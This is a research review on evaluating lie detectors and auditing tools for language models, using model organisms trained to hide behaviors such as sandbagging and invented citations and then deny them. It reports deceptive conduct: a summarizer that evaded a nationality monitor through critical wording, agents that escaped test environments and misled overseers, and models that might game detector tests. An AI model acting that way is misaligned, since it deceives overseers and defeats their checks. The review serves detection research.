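Researchers can score a deception detector only on cases where somebody knows that the model deceived. Models rarely deceive without prompting, so researchers often create these cases by training a model to behave in a certain way and deny it. They then test whether a detector can identify the deception. Because the experimenters chose the behavior, they don't have to rely on the model's own account of it. The quirky models that err for Bob and the model organism that marks suspected tests with a sign both use this idea.

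Testing a lie detector requires knowing what the model believes as well as how it behaves, because a lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. The training may instead have convinced it that the sky is green, so that it is sincere but wrong. Or it may have learned to produce "green" after questions about the sky as a conditioned response, without any sense of asserting a falsehood. The output is the same in all three cases, so if the experimenters label it a lie every time, a perfect lie detector will seem to fail on the sincere model and the conditioned one.

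### Three ways to mislabel deception

Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways experimenters can get the label wrong.

**Strategic or reflexive.** Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarized loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, but Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that it only acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities and fooled the monitor without intending to, as a stick insect fools predators. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behavior depends on what the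 monitor can detect.

In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it wrote the reply as a scene, with narration about the agent's rigid posture and adrenaline. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been role-playing, with no intent to fool anyone, like a novelist writing dialogue. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

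**Lying or changed belief.** A request to stop role-playing almost always made Gemini return to its real identity after a MASK prompt, but rarely did so after a prompt that plainly stated it was Qwen. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this lasting effect. A plausible claim in a prompt may therefore change what the model takes to be true, while an obvious fiction does not. Experimenters who compare each statement with the model's answer in a neutral context would label both cases as lies.

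### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete.

| Workaround | Attraction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Falsehoods are easier to elicit than strategic deception | A known falsehood also depends on belief, so all three problems return |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is usually unambiguous | Sound for the models of 2025, but unstated deception gets the label "honest" |
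| Train a known belief into a model | The experimenters choose the belief | They must still check that the model holds it, as with any other belief |
| Study deception in realistic tasks | Actions can contradict statements | There are more rival explanations, and models may not yet deceive strategically there |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple lies generalize | This may turn out to be true | Nobody can test it without clear cases of strategic deception |

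The fourth verdict needs an update. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. Researchers can study these incidents as natural cases, but they still have to work out why the agent acted as it did.

If a model readily admits a belief it was trained to hold, an auditor can ask about it and does not need a detector, but if the model conceals the belief everywhere, the experimenters cannot confirm that the training worked. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. For example, a belief about the user's gender can influence other answers even while the model denies holding that belief.

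### What would count as a belief

Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior. This works well for animals because their goals are fairly obvious. A dog that wants food and runs to the kitchen probably believes there is food in the kitchen. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model's statements are also its only actions, so there is no other behavior to check them against.

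Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers should make up for this limited behavior by looking inside the model. They propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** what researchers read from the representation is mostly correct on claims that the model should know. Otherwise, beliefs would not help explain why the model performs well.
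- **Coherence:** the readings are logically consistent and survive rephrasing. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation to produce its output, so changing it from true to false should make the model perform worse.

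No single condition is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence does little to distinguish "true" from "true and easy to verify online", because the two are about equally coherent. Contrast-consistent search has the same weakness. Use is hard to test because a deceiver benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, so nobody can predict how a changed belief should affect the output without knowing what the model is trying to do.

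These conditions also show why hidden beliefs are hard to detect. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts that the model has surely learned. To apply the same reading to "I have a secret goal", they have to rely on uniformity, and Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against it. Even for statements about cities, the direction for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negated sentences.

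### Thirteen models with a checked belief

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the intended behavior appeared. The three researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, then trained organisms of their own:

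1. They wrote a prompt describing a hidden behavior. It told the model to reason about the behavior openly but to deny it in the answer.
2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about 2,000 questions, some that should trigger the behavior and others that tested its limits. The researchers mixed in ordinary trivia.
3. The original model answered the questions with the prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections.
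4. The researchers removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the corrected answers.

One kind of organism believes that the user is a woman, and another that the user is a man. A third deliberately does badly on math questions in English but not in other languages. The other four have behaviors such as inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers trained each kind on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and dropped one organism that did not lie consistently, leaving 13.

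In one of two checks on the beliefs, the researchers kept an answer only if the model's reasoning clearly showed the belief. For example, when a user asked the first model organism whether it thought they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew the user was female, then replied that it had no information. But the training data included such reasoning, so the model might have learned to write it without believing it.

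The second check therefore used new tasks in which the belief matters but the question does not ask about it. For example, an organism that believes the user is a woman should use the feminine form when translating "I was very pleased" into French for the user. The gender organisms showed the intended belief in 60% of such cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. On 94% of new math questions, the math organisms reasoned about underperforming. Even a firm belief would not produce 100%, because many of these questions have good answers that do not depend on it. For comparison, an earlier organism trained to believe the user was a woman assumed the user was a man in 23% of cases.

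### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- **The Apollo probe**, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from true facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. Its score is an average over the words of the reply.
- **The follow-up probe** reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question "Did you lie?"
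- **The unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
- **The judge**, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer and rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

They first tested the detectors on 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that had instructions to lie about trivia. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without such instructions. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The researchers then asked the 13 organisms about their hidden behaviors and, as a control, about behaviors they did not have. The table gives the medians for both kinds of lying:

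| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Judge | – | 0.82 | – | – |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was close to chance, but it still tended to score lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75). Part of the problem is the cutoff, which the researchers set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies. An auditor would need labeled lies from the model under audit to find a better cutoff.

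The drop also has different causes for different detectors. Cooney and colleagues gave the prompts about the user's gender to a Qwen model without fine-tuning it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did no better than guessing on this model either, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie however it arises. The follow-up probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning causes its failure on the trained gender organisms.

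**A corrected catch rate.** The original work on the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies in role-play scenarios while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe classifies each reply by its average score, but the code set the cutoff using the scores of individual words pooled across all replies, which gives long replies more influence. Suppose that out of 1,000 ordinary replies, 980 have 200 words each and low scores, and 20 have ten words each and high scores. The short replies contain only 0.1% of the words, so a cutoff that flags 1% of words could flag all 20, or 2% of replies. Correcting the cutoff lowered the probe's catch rate to 73.2%.

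*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing. The researchers had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the follow-up probe separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones with an AUROC of 0.901. But the prompt alone revealed the label, since every false answer followed a character prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.328.

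The probe may have been detecting whether an answer follows instructions. It scored 0.141 in a separate test where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it. The researchers then trained a follow-up probe on facts together with examples where following the instructions meant giving the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt. They expect other misleading features remain, partly because the follow-up probe on another model passed all the tests for specific confusions but scored only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

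### Why a test contains only detectable lies

To show that a model organism is lying, experimenters must show that it believes something it denies, which is already a form of lie detection. So their test can include only lies that some method can detect in at least one setting. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity and credit Smith and colleagues with the point.

They selected lies whose reasoning revealed the belief, then found that the best detector was a judge that reads the reasoning. They acknowledge that this selection partly explains the judge's 0.82. The test of prompted lies shows how much the judge depends on written reasoning. The judge scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models, which reason in writing before they answer, but only 0.53 on Llama-3.3-70B, which does not.

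Such selection can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies and its reasoning reveals 400 of them. A judge catches 360 of these and none of the other 600, while a probe catches 60% of both kinds. In a test of only the 400 verified lies, the judge catches 90% and the probe 60%. Over all 1,000 lies, the judge catches 36% and the probe still catches 60%.

Verifying beliefs another way would change which detectors benefit, but the test would still leave out lies that no method can find. Cooney and colleagues also suspect that lies one method can detect are easier for other methods to detect. If so, the scores of all four detectors are too high.

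Hollinsworth and colleagues have since shown that probes can do much better on hidden goals. They trained theirs on 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation usually shows whether a statement is false. Typically, the assistant gives a wrong answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes. A labeler can mark this as false without investigating the model's beliefs. Their most powerful probe is a small network that combines activations from several layers and many words, whereas each probe that Cooney and colleagues tested reads a single layer.

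The test used two organisms that both deny having a particular goal, but only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the two transcripts have the same structure, so a reader could not tell which denial is false. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. The earlier detectors therefore did poorly on trained lies because of their own limitations, not because the information was missing.

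However, Hollinsworth and colleagues used Cooney and colleagues' setting, where the organisms reason openly about what they hide. Removing the reasoning from the transcript prevents the probe from reading it, but adds no lies that the reasoning would not have revealed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may clearly support it, the model may say it once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model may have done well on training data in a way that required the belief. The last kind could cover a belief the model never expresses. But someone who suspects that the model's answers are only a conditioned response will doubt that the belief was required, because a model can often do well on training data by learning which answers to give.

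Even the simplest labels can be wrong if the answer key contains errors. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about dangerous biology or a similar topic correctly in neutral contexts but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key in 34% of the cases labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. The checker makes mistakes too, but their own spot checks found a similarly high error rate in the underlying questions. When the key is wrong, a model labeled as lying may have changed a wrong answer to a correct one.

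### Finding an objective instead of a belief

Auditing games don't require settling what a model believes. One group trains a hidden objective into a model, and another group is scored on whether it identifies that objective correctly. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that secretly tried to exploit the biases of the reward model used in its training, and three teams found the objective. A person can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

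*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the game repeatable by using an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapters on the same set of 56 models, which covers 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. There are four models for each behavior, combining two ways to install it with two ways to train the model not to confess. The investigator questions a model at length and then makes ten guesses. A language model decides whether any of them matches the description of the installed behavior.

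The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the audited model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a second model write many openings for the audited model to continue as raw text, outside the usual chat format. A similar tool has the audited model write the user's side of a conversation. This revealed that one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, because the users it invented claimed to work there. The investigator rarely found this behavior without the tool. With it, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of the models and 14 of 16 on another. The hidden information still appeared in text these models generated, though not when they answered as an assistant.

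Tools that use activations helped less, and one of them, steering the models toward honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models' outputs often described faults the models did not have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

The results depended on how the researchers had trained the organisms. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group. These models had learned their behavior from documents describing it and were trained to conceal it by imitating evasive answers. On the hardest group, the rate was 22.2%. Those models had learned from example conversations, and their concealment training also penalized confessions. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on this group. Nobody knows which kind of organism better resembles a model that develops a hidden objective by itself.

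Before the concealment training, the models often confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviors, which is a step toward a claim about belief. But Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama-3.3-70B, from which the main organisms are derived, about four of the behaviors, and it confessed to each in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of the organisms' confessions may therefore reflect a general tendency to say yes.

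The score doesn't depend on whether the model is aware of the installed behavior. This is an advantage for safety work because a model can have a harmful objective without knowing it. Such a model would deny the objective honestly, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial. But the score only measures how well a tool finds what the experimenters installed. The organisms may also have problems inherited from the original model, and an investigator who reports one of those gets no credit.

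### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one tool among several. It needs only a moderate signal and may respond to something merely correlated with lying, as long as it helps auditors find harmful behavior. Auditing games can support this hope directly, at least for models that resemble the organisms. The follow-up probe's 0.65 on trained lies also supports it somewhat.

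Under the strong hope, a detector would justify statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". Suppose a model denies the goal and the detector does not flag the denial. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model is hiding the goal, t the share of lies that the detector catches, and f the share of honest denials that it flags. The remaining probability that the model is hiding the goal is

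π(1 − t) / [π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose π is 20%. A detector that catches 33% of lies and flags 3% of honest denials has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, like the follow-up probe on trained lies. When it doesn't flag a denial, the probability falls from 20% to about 15%. With the rates of 94% and 3% that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured, it falls to 1.5%, well within the 95% standard.

But the second calculation assumes that the detector also catches 94% of lies that nobody has verified. If it catches fewer than about 80% of those, the conclusion no longer meets the standard. A test made up of verified lies cannot measure this rate, so a higher score on such a test does not by itself fulfill the strong hope.

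Cooney and colleagues describe two further gaps. Developers of the most advanced models have far more computing power and data than the people who build organisms, so their training may produce lies that are harder to detect. A capable model might also recognize when a lie detector is being tested and tell lies that are easy to catch until the test is over. The researchers suggest training organisms to evade the detectors, but they have not yet done this.

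Smith and colleagues propose a way to test a lie detector without labeling individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards bluffing, so each should win half the time. If one wins more often when given the detector, the detector must provide useful information. The game would have to rule out shortcuts. In Werewolf, where some players are secretly werewolves working against the rest, a detector could help just by recognizing a player's role, since werewolves have more reason to lie. And if players can read each other's private reasoning, they may spot lies without a detector.
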